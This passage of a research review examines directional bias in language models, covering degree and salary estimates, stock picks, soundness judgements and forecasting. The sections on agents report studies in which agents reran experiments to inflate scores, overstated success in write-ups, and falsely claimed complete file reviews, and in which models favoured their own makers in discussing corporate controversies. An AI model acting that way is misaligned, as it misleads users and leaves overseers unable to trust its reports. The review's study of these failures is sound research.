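This ratio was 28% higher for AI programmes than for matched programmes. If a model correctly estimates that an information technology programme awarded nine degrees, its typical estimate for an AI programme that also awarded nine would be about twelve. The ratio is very sensitive in small programmes. Estimating one degree where there were none gives a ratio of 2, as does estimating 19 where there were nine.

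| Records compared | Number of records | Extra overestimation for AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 608 | 28% | 13% to 46% |
| AI and general computing | 270 | 37% | 14% to 65% |
| AI and computer science | 84 | 39% | 5% to 83% |
| Programmes with a record for the previous year | 462 | 15% | 0.3% to 31% |
| Programmes at the same institution | 116 | 33% | 0.2% to 75% |

A general preference for high technology cannot easily explain these gaps, because it would have inflated the estimates for computer science too. A tendency to overrate new things could still explain them. Among the records available for matching, 27% of those for AI programmes had no counterpart from the previous year, compared with 7% of the others. A new programme may take years to produce its first graduates, so a model that treats it as established will give too high an estimate. When the researchers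 kept only programmes with a record for the previous year, the effect fell by half and was barely distinguishable from chance.

The result also varies widely between years and models. The extra overestimation was 18% in 2022, 8% in 2023 and 54% in 2024, and the first two figures could be due to chance. Across models, it ranged from 7% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5. For five of the eleven models, the confidence interval included zero.

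Hype in the training text could explain much of what remains. News about AI courses tends to report how many students are enrolling, and a model trained on such stories may predict that they will graduate sooner than they do. Outdated knowledge could also inflate the salary estimates. If AI job titles once carried a large pay premium that shrank as more employers adopted them, a model trained on older text would still predict the large premium. However, outdated knowledge would tend to make a model underestimate the number of graduates in a growing field.

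In either case the estimates would still be wrong, but the cause would be the text the models learned from. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest two further causes: developers tell models in their instructions that they are AI assistants, and the people who rate answers during post-training may prefer ambitious ones. The study did not test any of these explanations. Researchers could separate hype from a special preference for AI by repeating the title experiment with other fashionable technologies, such as blockchain or quantum computing.

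More AI graduates mean more competition for jobs, so a high estimate of AI degrees is not necessarily good news for a student choosing a subject, although the paper describes such estimates as "more favorable". The salary result is the clearer case of valence bias, at least for someone looking for work.

### Technology shares

There is little comparable research on other technologies, and most of it concerns investment advice. Chatbots recommend many technology shares, but this may be because those companies are often in the news. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected daily share recommendations from several models and found that they depended mainly on how much media attention a company received. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026), the recommended companies appeared in nearly ten times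 as many news articles as the average company. One version of ChatGPT kept 18% to 20% of its portfolio in Nvidia, which makes chips for AI.

The portfolios' returns were not significantly better than those of similar shares, so there is no sign that the models had picked undervalued shares.

In an older study, *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) measured the preference for technology by asking ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000. The recommended portfolios held over 5% more in technology than a fund that tracks the world's stock markets, but they also held over 8% more in "consumer cyclical" companies, which sell things such as cars and holidays that people buy mostly in good times. More than 93% of the money in shares went to American companies, compared with 59% for the fund. Technology makes up a larger part of the American market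 than of the world market, so a preference for American companies could account for some of the extra technology. Most of these tests used models from 2023, but the portfolios recommended by the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were even more concentrated in the same two sectors.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tried to remove the effect of outside information by giving six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 well-known shares. Each model decided ten times per share, and its preference score was

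|number of "buy" decisions − number of "sell" decisions| / 10.

DeepSeek-V3 was the only model whose highest score among the eleven sectors was for technology (0.84). This does not show that it favored buying technology shares, because the score is an absolute value. A model that always bought them and a model that always sold them would both score 1.

Most of the six models also preferred to bet against recent price trends. In contrast, Winder and colleagues found that chatbots put too much money into heavily traded shares, and Carlin and colleagues found that chatbots favoured shares whose prices had been rising. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues named each company and supplied the arguments, while the models in the other two studies had to come up with the companies themselves, which favours names that appear often in the training text.

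Past returns could also lead models to favor technology shares. Notes on a finance talk, published by Princeton (2026), report that models asked to rank shares by expected return relied heavily on past returns. The models were too optimistic about expected returns but too pessimistic about how well a share would do in the best tenth of cases. A model that extrapolates like this will recommend technology shares after a boom and avoid them after a crash.

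An experiment described in Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) has the same problem. More than 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, which had risen sharply, and forecast the price a month ahead. Those who consulted ChatGPT made more optimistic and less accurate forecasts than those who discussed it with colleagues. The experiment covered only one share and one month, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT encouraged optimism about AI, about shares in general or about anything that had recently gone up. The colleagues may also have made one another more cautious.

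### Attitudes to AI compared with people's

Early chatbots gave more positive answers about advanced AI than the people surveyed. In *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (2025), Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa describe a test, run around the start of 2024, in which seven models answered 39 questions about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). AGI is AI that can learn and solve problems across as many fields as a person can. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the models' average scores ranged from 3.32 for Google's Bard to 4.12 for GPT-4. The human average was 2.97, almost exactly neutral.

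These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced all seven models. The human baseline was also weak. It combined three online samples of 134, 132 and 71 people, mostly from Serbia, and the sample averages ranged from 2.75 to 3.09. Two samples came from university networks and the third from a community of futurists.

Whether a model looks biased here also depends on the baseline. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the American public. A model that matched either group's views would look biased compared with the other group.

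A single score from negative to positive also hides mixed feelings. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. The average was 56.7 on a scale from 0 (AI will do more harm than good) to 100 (more good than harm). No study appears to have asked both current models and a representative sample of the public separate questions about benefits and risks.

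### Why inflated rewards do not imply understated dangers

A model can predict large benefits from AI and still rate it as dangerous, as many of the British respondents did. Increasingly powerful AI systems could even lead employers to pay high salaries while also creating serious risks. The danger estimates therefore need a separate test, and the one large comparison available does not show models rating the worst danger as negligible.

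Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
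| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The typical model gave a probability twice as high as the typical researcher did. But the researchers' mean was higher, because some researchers gave very high probabilities. Which group looks more worried therefore depends on which average is used, and neither average is a correct answer against which to measure bias.

Kauk suggests that the models largely repeat an average of what people have written, so their answers are probably not independent judgements. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The probabilities rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Yes-bias might have raised all the figures, since Kauk asked only about the catastrophe and not about the chance of avoiding it. Even a model that gives extinction a substantial probability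 could understate more ordinary harms, such as faulty medical advice or lost jobs.

There is better evidence that some models play down bad news about the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than those of other companies. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

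The scale for this partiality ran from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about the others. The score for xAI was 0.15. In one of the most extreme answers, Claude Opus 4.7 discussed a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and advised the user not to change anything significant.

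A model may treat harm by some companies more leniently than harm by others, which is a bias toward those companies and not toward AI as a whole. For example, it could excuse its own maker and be too harsh on every competitor, and its answers might then overstate the industry's failings on average. Company names can also affect forecasts in either direction. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher that language models would lead to AGI by 2035 when a tweet tagged Anthropic than when it tagged other companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the tweet tagged Google.

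Researchers could adapt the salary experiment to test whether models understate the dangers of AI. They could ask models to estimate recorded injuries from products with and without AI, matched by type, age and number of users, and then compare the signed errors. If models underestimated injuries more for AI products than for the others, that would be direct evidence of a bias towards reassurance about AI.

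## Judgements of whether research will work

Most language models approve too many weak research plans when prompted normally, and reject too many good ones when told to be strict. The main evidence is *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models spot a badly designed study before anyone runs it. These judgements affect technology news because a claim that a new method works depends on someone deciding first that the idea is sound and later that the experiment succeeded. AI agents, which are models that run code and use other software over many steps, now make both decisions. They often describe the results of their own experiments more favourably than their logs justify.

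### From papers to proposals

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviews are public. Reviewers score each paper's soundness out of 4, separately from its overall quality. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed. They counted soundness as high if the average score was at least 3 and low if it was at most 2, and dropped the papers in between.

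Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper into a proposal. It extracted the hypothesis and the planned experiments in nearly the original wording and left out the results. To catch invented details, two other models split each proposal into individual claims and checked each one against the paper. About a third of the proposals failed this check because the paper supported fewer than 70% of their claims. The final set has 641 proposals of high soundness and 458 of low soundness, called "sound" and "weak" below.

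One of the weak proposals would have a neural network make negative numbers positive instead of setting them to zero. The predicted result is "more individualized" representations, and the only planned test uses small images of handwritten digits. The proposal's average soundness score was 1.0.

Twelve models read the hypothesis and experiments of each proposal, wrote a justification, and rated the plan's rigour as "low" or "high".

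### How to read a false-positive rate

The *false-positive rate* is the share of weak proposals that a model passes as sound. Suppose a model judges 100 proposals, with these invented results:

| | Model says sound | Model says weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound proposals | 54 | 6 | 60 |

The false-positive rate, the share of weak proposals that were approved, is 30 / 40 = 75%. The share of approved proposals that are weak also depends on the 54 sound proposals that were approved, and is 30 / (30 + 54), or 36%.

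If 80 of the 100 proposals were weak and the model treated each kind as before, it would pass 60 weak proposals and 18 sound ones. The false-positive rate would still be 75%, but now 77% of the approved proposals would be weak. The screening achieves very little in either case, since 40% of the proposals were weak to begin with in the first case and 80% in the second.

### Results under two prompts

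The average false-positive rate in SoundnessBench was 74.0%. Ho and colleagues call this an "optimism bias" and tried to correct it with a stricter prompt, which told the models to answer "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear. The table shows the percentage of proposals that each of six models passed under each prompt.

| Model | Weak, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Weak, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
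|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 98.0 | 99.4 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 98.9 | 12.9 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0 | 96.1 | 10.9 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 97.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8 | 94.8 | 5.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 74.0 | 91.8 | 19.9 | 36.1 |

A high false-positive rate shows optimism only if false negatives are rarer. Across both kinds of proposal, the average model approved about 84% under the standard prompt, whereas 58% were sound according to the reviewers' scores, a signed error of +26 percentage points. The strict prompt lowered the average approval rate to about 29%, an error of −29 points, so it replaced the optimistic bias with a slightly larger pessimistic one.

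GPT-5.4 doesn't fit the description of optimism at all. Under the standard prompt it passed about 162 weak proposals and rejected about 163 sound ones, so it approved almost exactly as many as the reviewers' scores would. It made plenty of mistakes, but they had no overall direction. (With a different mix of proposals they would have: in a pile of mostly weak ones, GPT-5.4 would approve too many.)

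The strict prompt hardly changed how well the average model could tell sound proposals from weak ones. On average, models passed sound proposals more often than weak ones by 17.8 percentage points under the standard prompt and 16.2 under the strict prompt. Random guessing would give a gap of zero. A rule based only on proposal length did better than the average model under either prompt, with a gap of 21.8 points, although the researchers used the reviewers' labels to set the length cut-off.

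The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's gap grew from 25 points under the standard prompt to 39 under the strict one, so strictness helped it. GPT-5.4's gap fell from 39 points to zero because it rejected every proposal under the strict prompt. It may have been following the instructions more than being pessimistic, since the strict prompt told models to prefer "low" if information was incomplete, and a short summary of a paper always lacks some information.

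Judgements of novelty are just as sensitive to wording. In *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026), the research institute Ai2 describes a test in which six models rated research ideas and picked the more novel of two. In one experiment, changing a few words of the prompt shifted a model's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The answer to a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a model's settled opinion of an idea, if it has one.

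### Is it optimism?

Reviewers make mistakes, so some of the "weak" proposals may be sound. Two people checked a small sample of 60 proposals, and 84.6% of their completed checks supported the label. Even if 15.4% of the "weak" labels were wrong and the models passed every mislabelled proposal, the false-positive rate for the rest would still be about 69%, so errors on that scale can't explain the result.

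A harder problem is that the reviewers knew more than the models did. They read each whole paper, including the results, and may have marked down its soundness for faults that were not visible in the proposal. Ho and colleagues accept this limitation and claim to measure soundness only as far as it can be judged from the proposal.

Two of their examples suggest that the models have more than one weakness. The first proposal is for a system that learns from sound and video together but later needs only one of them. The reviewers complained of unfair comparisons and missing *ablations*, which are tests that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. GPT-5.4 noticed the shortage of ablations. It also noticed that the plan promised efficiency without naming a way to measure it, and it still rated the plan as highly rigorous. It evidently had a lower bar than the reviewers, since it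 had found some of the faults. (The paper also prints replies from Gemini and Claude under this example, but they discuss a different proposal, about image segmentation.)

The second proposal is for FreeLM, a small language model that supposedly needs no extra training for each task. The plan compares FreeLM, which had trained on the tasks being tested, with models such as GPT-3 that had not. A reader could infer this from a later experiment, which removes four sets of tasks from FreeLM's training data, including two that appear in the main test. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed this flaw in the comparison and called the comparison models "strong and appropriate".

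Yes-bias could produce the same false-positive rate as optimism. Both prompts ask how rigorous a plan is, not how flawed it is, so a model that tends to answer "high" would look optimistic. Asking how flawed the same plans are would help to separate the two explanations. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. This rules out the crudest form of yes-bias for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 was already the least lenient of the twelve models, so the result is little evidence about Llama 3.3, which passed nearly everything.

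Post-training doesn't seem to cause this leniency, at least in the one model where the researchers could check. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B passed 81.0% of the weak proposals, and the chat version passed 80.8%. Using a larger model didn't help much either. The 35-billion-parameter model was more lenient than the smallest model in the same family, which has 2 billion parameters, but somewhat better at telling weak proposals from sound ones. It passed 80.8% of the weak proposals and 92.8% of the sound ones, compared with 69.0% and 71.8% for the smallest model.

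Soundness also differs from success, because reviewers would give a high score to a well-designed experiment even if it showed that an idea fails. SoundnessBench therefore measures leniency about research design, and a lenient model could still expect most new methods to disappoint. To test optimism about results, researchers would have to ask a model how likely an experiment is to succeed and then run the experiment. People also find it difficult to predict which ideas will succeed. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, but the advantage disappeared once experts had carried out the ideas.

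### Agents that report on their own experiments

An agent's account of its own work is easier to check, because the logs record what it did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a check by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method for language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had published too recently for either model to know.

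The write-ups of Sol's and Fable 5's methods both implied success. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The researchers found the overstatement by comparing the agents' transcripts with their write-ups. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If its score averages 60 with a standard deviation of 1 between runs, the best of ten runs will average about 61.5. In the transcript, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the scores, and Sol's didn't mention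 them. The transcripts also showed that the methods drew on existing work that the write-ups barely acknowledged.

Valence bias may be the wrong name for this behaviour. In the transcripts, both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, so their working notes were more accurate than their reports. Owen and Bye can't say how far the behaviour was deliberate. A reader who sees only the report is misled either way, but a model that oversells results it understands needs a different remedy from one that misjudges them. The test covered only two models and one research problem.

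### Claims to have finished the work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared reports with logs on a much larger scale in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They tested agents based on twelve models on five jobs that involved reviewing a collection of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's records. By this lenient standard, the agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

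| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It had read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It had not read everything | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues class the first two kinds of report as misleading. These reports accounted for 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

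These claims could falsely reassure users. The researchers had hidden defects in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more (77%), but they at least warned their users.

However, the design can detect errors in only one direction. If an agent opened every file, the researchers recorded the run as complete whatever the agent reported, so they would miss an agent that read everything and then understated its work. The rates may also be higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably bring out the behaviour.

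They suggest that post-training may reward reports that look complete, because a person rating an answer often can't see whether the agent did the work. They didn't test this. If they are right, the cause resembles the one researchers propose for sycophancy, in which training favours whatever raters like to read.

### Wrong numbers and strict judges

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers by nine AI agents that had each attempted fifteen open research problems. People traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the claims without proper support used a number from the files that belonged to another experiment, measure or run. Such errors can make a result look better or worse. To find out whether they tend to favour the agents, researchers would have to compare each wrong number with the right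 one and record the direction of the error.

Searching the files for a reported number doesn't solve the problem, because this accepted 87% to 95% of the misplaced numbers. Reading the paper alone is worse still. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges with human experts on 50 research runs. A judge that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked, while one that could also inspect the code, logs and data and followed a detailed checklist found 80.7%.

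Automatic checks can also be too strict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a number only if the surrounding text points to the right source. It was correct for 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But people who examined the uncertified claims could trace 57% of them in one sample and 72% in another. Treating the agents' uncertified claims as false would therefore be wrong more often than not.

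The verdict on a whole paper also depends on the judge. The AI judge used in the original test passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. On a sample of 30, a second judge built on a different model passed twice as many as the first. The first judge could be too severe or the second too lenient, and telling which would require trusted verdicts on the same papers.

Some agents correct their own optimism. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents started with marketable claims and later replaced them with negative results. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five errors before the final draft.

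## Forecasts checked against what happened

*OptimismBench* used fictional scenarios, so nobody could check whether a 57% chance of success was too high. Forecasts of real events can be checked against what happened. The best AI systems now forecast real events about as accurately as the best people, but this is little evidence about valence bias, because the usual accuracy scores measure the size of errors and ignore their direction.

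### How accurate the best systems are

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has held tournaments between AI programs ("bots") and professional forecasters since 2024. A typical bot collects recent news about a question, gives it to one or more language models and submits a probability. In the tournament from January to April 2026, the bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

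The team of the ten best bots scored −1.25 against the professionals (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means the teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20.03. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, so on a yes/no question −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%. A score of −1.25 corresponds to about 69% instead of 70%.

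The summer tournament was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score as −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from both zero and the spring result. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The score depends heavily on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, shows a similar trend. It compares AI forecasts with those of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically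 indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

This comparison is less direct than the Metaculus one. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered newer questions since, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the old baseline and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they usually do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

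### Why these scores have no direction

Suppose two harms each have a 50% chance of happening, and one of them does. A professional gives both a 50% chance, a reassuring bot gives both 40%, and an alarmist bot gives both 60%. Compared with the professional, the reassuring bot loses 22 points on the harm that happened and gains 18 on the one that didn't, for an average of −2. The alarmist bot also averages −2, because it gains 18 on the harm that happened and loses 22 on the other. A lean of ten percentage points in either direction would therefore lower the average score by only 2 points, which is well within the confidence interval for the spring tournament.

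The Brier score has the same blind spot. If an event has a true chance *q* and a forecaster always answers *q* + *d*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + *d*².

Squaring *d* also makes a moderate lean hard to see in the score. A lean of 5 percentage points adds only 0.05² = 0.0025, but for someone deciding whether to keep a battery in the hallway, it could be the difference between a 10% and a 5% chance of a fire. A constant lean of 14 points would produce about the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025, but so could unsystematic errors.

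### Separating valence bias from yes-bias

Anyone with a list of forecasts and outcomes can find the direction of a valence bias. They first label each yes/no question by whether "yes" would be good or bad for the people concerned. "Will the manufacturer recall the battery?" goes in the bad group, and "Will the battery win a design prize?" in the good one. They then average the signed errors (forecast minus outcome) within each group.

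Yes-bias raises the average error in both groups. A lean towards good outcomes raises it in the good group and lowers it in the bad group by the same amount. Therefore

yes-bias = (average error in good group + average error in bad group) / 2

valence bias = (average error in good group − average error in bad group) / 2.

If a model's forecasts are on average 9 points too high for good events and 3 points too high for bad events, its yes-bias is (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 points and its valence bias is (9 − 3) / 2 = 3 points towards good news. A researcher who looked only at the bad events would call the model slightly alarmist, because the yes-bias raises those forecasts by 6 points and the valence bias lowers them by only 3.

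Unlike in *OptimismBench*, the valence bias does not cancel out, because the outcomes supply an independent check on each group.

The calculation assumes that yes-bias is equally strong in both groups. If it were 8 points for good events and 4 for bad ones, the same errors of 9 and 3 would come from a valence bias of only 1 point. Researchers can avoid this assumption by asking both whether each event will happen and whether it won't, then averaging the direct and implied probabilities before they calculate the error.

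Whoever labels the events as good or bad should not know the outcomes, because a person who knows that a merger led to layoffs may call it bad when most people at the time would have called it good. Some events have no single valence. A cut in interest rates, for example, helps borrowers and hurts savers, so the label has to name the people it refers to, or the question should go into a neutral group.

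Differences in base rates can also distort the result. Disasters are rarer than ordinary successes, and imprecise forecasts of rare events tend to be too high, so a forecaster with no valence bias could look pessimistic only because more of the bad events were rare. Comparing good and bad events with similar forecast probabilities reduces this problem.

The largest obstacle is usually having too few questions. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.16 typically misses by 40 percentage points on a single question (the square root of 0.16 is 0.4), and a 3-point bias is hard to detect among errors that large. Measuring valence bias to within ±3 points would take about 340 questions about good outcomes and 340 about bad ones. The professionals and bots shared 63 yes/no questions in the spring tournament, which would give a margin of about ±10 points even if they were split evenly between good and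 bad outcomes.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions takes far fewer questions than checking one forecaster against outcomes, because the outcome cancels when you subtract one forecaster's error from the other's. If the bots' and professionals' forecasts typically differed by 10 points, about 21 questions in each group would be enough for the same precision. The comparison would show only whether the bots lean further than the professionals, who may also lean.

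### Twelve models from 2023

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The 1,007 forecasts gave an average probability of 57.35% for "yes", but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved that way. On average, the forecasts were about 12 points too high.

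Schoenegger and colleagues suggest acquiescence as the cause and report that the average forecast was significantly above 50%, with a test statistic of 86.20. That figure is close to what a comparison with 0% would give. A comparison with 50% gives about 11, which is still very large, but it assumes the 1,007 forecasts are independent when they concern only 31 events. If each event had had a true chance of 57%, 14 or fewer would still have happened about 12% of the time. The models may therefore have been less biased than they looked, with fewer events than expected happening by chance.

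The study also didn't sort the questions by valence. They covered topics including conflict in the Middle East, Indian air quality and literary prizes, so inflated "yes" answers could have made the future look better or worse. The lean toward "yes" wasn't apparent from the models' accuracy, since the median of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for a crowd of human forecasters.

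Developers have since replaced these models, and their successors may behave differently. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to four models from 2024. With a plain prompt, the models' forecasts averaged 45.3%. The lean may remain even though this average is below 50%, because the share of events that happened may have been lower still.

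### A human crowd that favours good outcomes

*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a calculation close to the one described above, but for people's forecasts instead of models'. It uses data from Manifold, a website where users bet play money on yes/no questions and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In 6,150 markets where users asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, the final prices averaged 49.4%, but the answer was "yes" in only 45.0% of cases, an error of +4.4 points. The error was +0.9 points in markets on outside events opened by users who never asked about themselves.

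The researchers then separated out the outcomes that the person would not want, such as falling ill or breaking a streak. The table gives forecast minus outcome, while the paper gives outcome minus forecast.

| Named outcome | Markets | Average final price | Happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted or neutral | 5,856 | 50.5% | 45.9% | +4.6 |
| Unwanted | 294 | 27.7% | 27.2% | +0.5 |

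The formulas above give the crowd a yes-bias of about 2.5 points and a valence bias of about 2 points in favour of the person.

The valence result is tentative. Chen and colleagues ran seven exploratory tests, and the difference between wanted and unwanted outcomes was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.149). Their keyword rule found only about half the unwanted outcomes and left the rest in the larger group. When two people labelled a sample by hand, the estimated error for unwanted outcomes became −4.2 points, which would mean a stronger lean towards good news. That estimate depends largely on nine questions, and its confidence interval runs from −10.8 to +2.3.

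Most of these markets opened at 50%, and the error arose as other people traded. On the first day, traders lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the prices of unwanted personal outcomes by 6.4 points, but lowered those of other personal outcomes, mostly goals, by only 0.8. They may have shared the person's hopes, or taken the stated goal as evidence of what would happen because they knew little else about the person. Traders who had dealt with the person before were no better or worse than strangers at picking the winning side, which doesn't support the idea that friendship caused the error.

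Technology news is full of stated goals, such as a company's announcement that its battery will ship by spring. A forecaster who treats the announcement as evidence without asking how often such companies deliver on time could make the same error. However, the study did not cover companies, and public announcements may attract more sceptical traders than a stranger's gym plans do.

### What prompts and recalibration can hide

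A bot's tournament forecasts reflect its instructions as well as the model's judgement. Metaculus enters its own bots and prompts them to give the outcome "if nothing changed", then one scenario leading to "no" and one leading to "yes". It also tells them that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

In many news questions "no" means that nothing changes, so this advice would lower the probability of good and bad events alike. If it lowered every forecast by 6 points, the model whose errors were +9 for good events and +3 for bad ones would have errors of +3 and −3. Its average error would be zero, so it would look unbiased, but its valence bias would still be 3 points. The change matters to a user who asks only about dangers, because the model used to overstate their probability and would now understate it.

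Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts, and the average forecast ranged from 42.7% to 47.9%. Prompts that asked about the frequency of similar events produced the lowest averages. None of the prompts significantly improved accuracy, and two significantly reduced it, including one that asked for Bayesian reasoning (a formal method of updating probabilities from evidence). The range of about 5 points is larger than the valence bias in the example, so a bias measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

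Developers can also adjust forecasts after the model has made them. *Recalibration* fits a correction to past forecasts and outcomes and applies it to new ones. A common version works with log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

new log-odds = *s* × old log-odds + *c*.

The number *s* makes forecasts more or less extreme, and *c* moves them all up or down. The next table shows the effect of *s* = 1 and *c* = −0.24 on invented forecasts with the errors from the earlier example.

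| | Good events | Bad events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Original forecast | 59% | 53% | 56% |
| After recalibration | 53% | 47% | 50% |

Recalibration has removed the yes-bias but not the valence bias. The result also depends on the mix of questions used for the fit. If nine in ten were about bad events, the original average error would be only 3.6 points, and removing it would leave forecasts of bad events almost right and forecasts of good events still more than 5 points too high. Fitting a separate correction for each group would solve both problems, but only if the questions have been labelled by group.

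Developers who care only about accuracy have little reason to recalibrate forecasts. When Chen and colleagues used earlier personal markets to correct the prices in later ones, the Brier score improved only from 0.141 to 0.139, which could be chance. The traders' main weakness was that they could not tell future successes from future failures, and adjusting the probabilities cannot fix this.

Copying somebody else's forecast can also hide a model's own bias. The ForecastBench tournament shows entrants the prediction-market price for half of the questions. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price for 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994.

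*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined how much the market price contributes to forecast scores. On ForecastBench's index, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The signed errors of forecasts made with the price would therefore mostly reflect the market. Researchers who want to know which way a model leans should use forecasts it made without seeing the price.

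### When news makes a forecast worse

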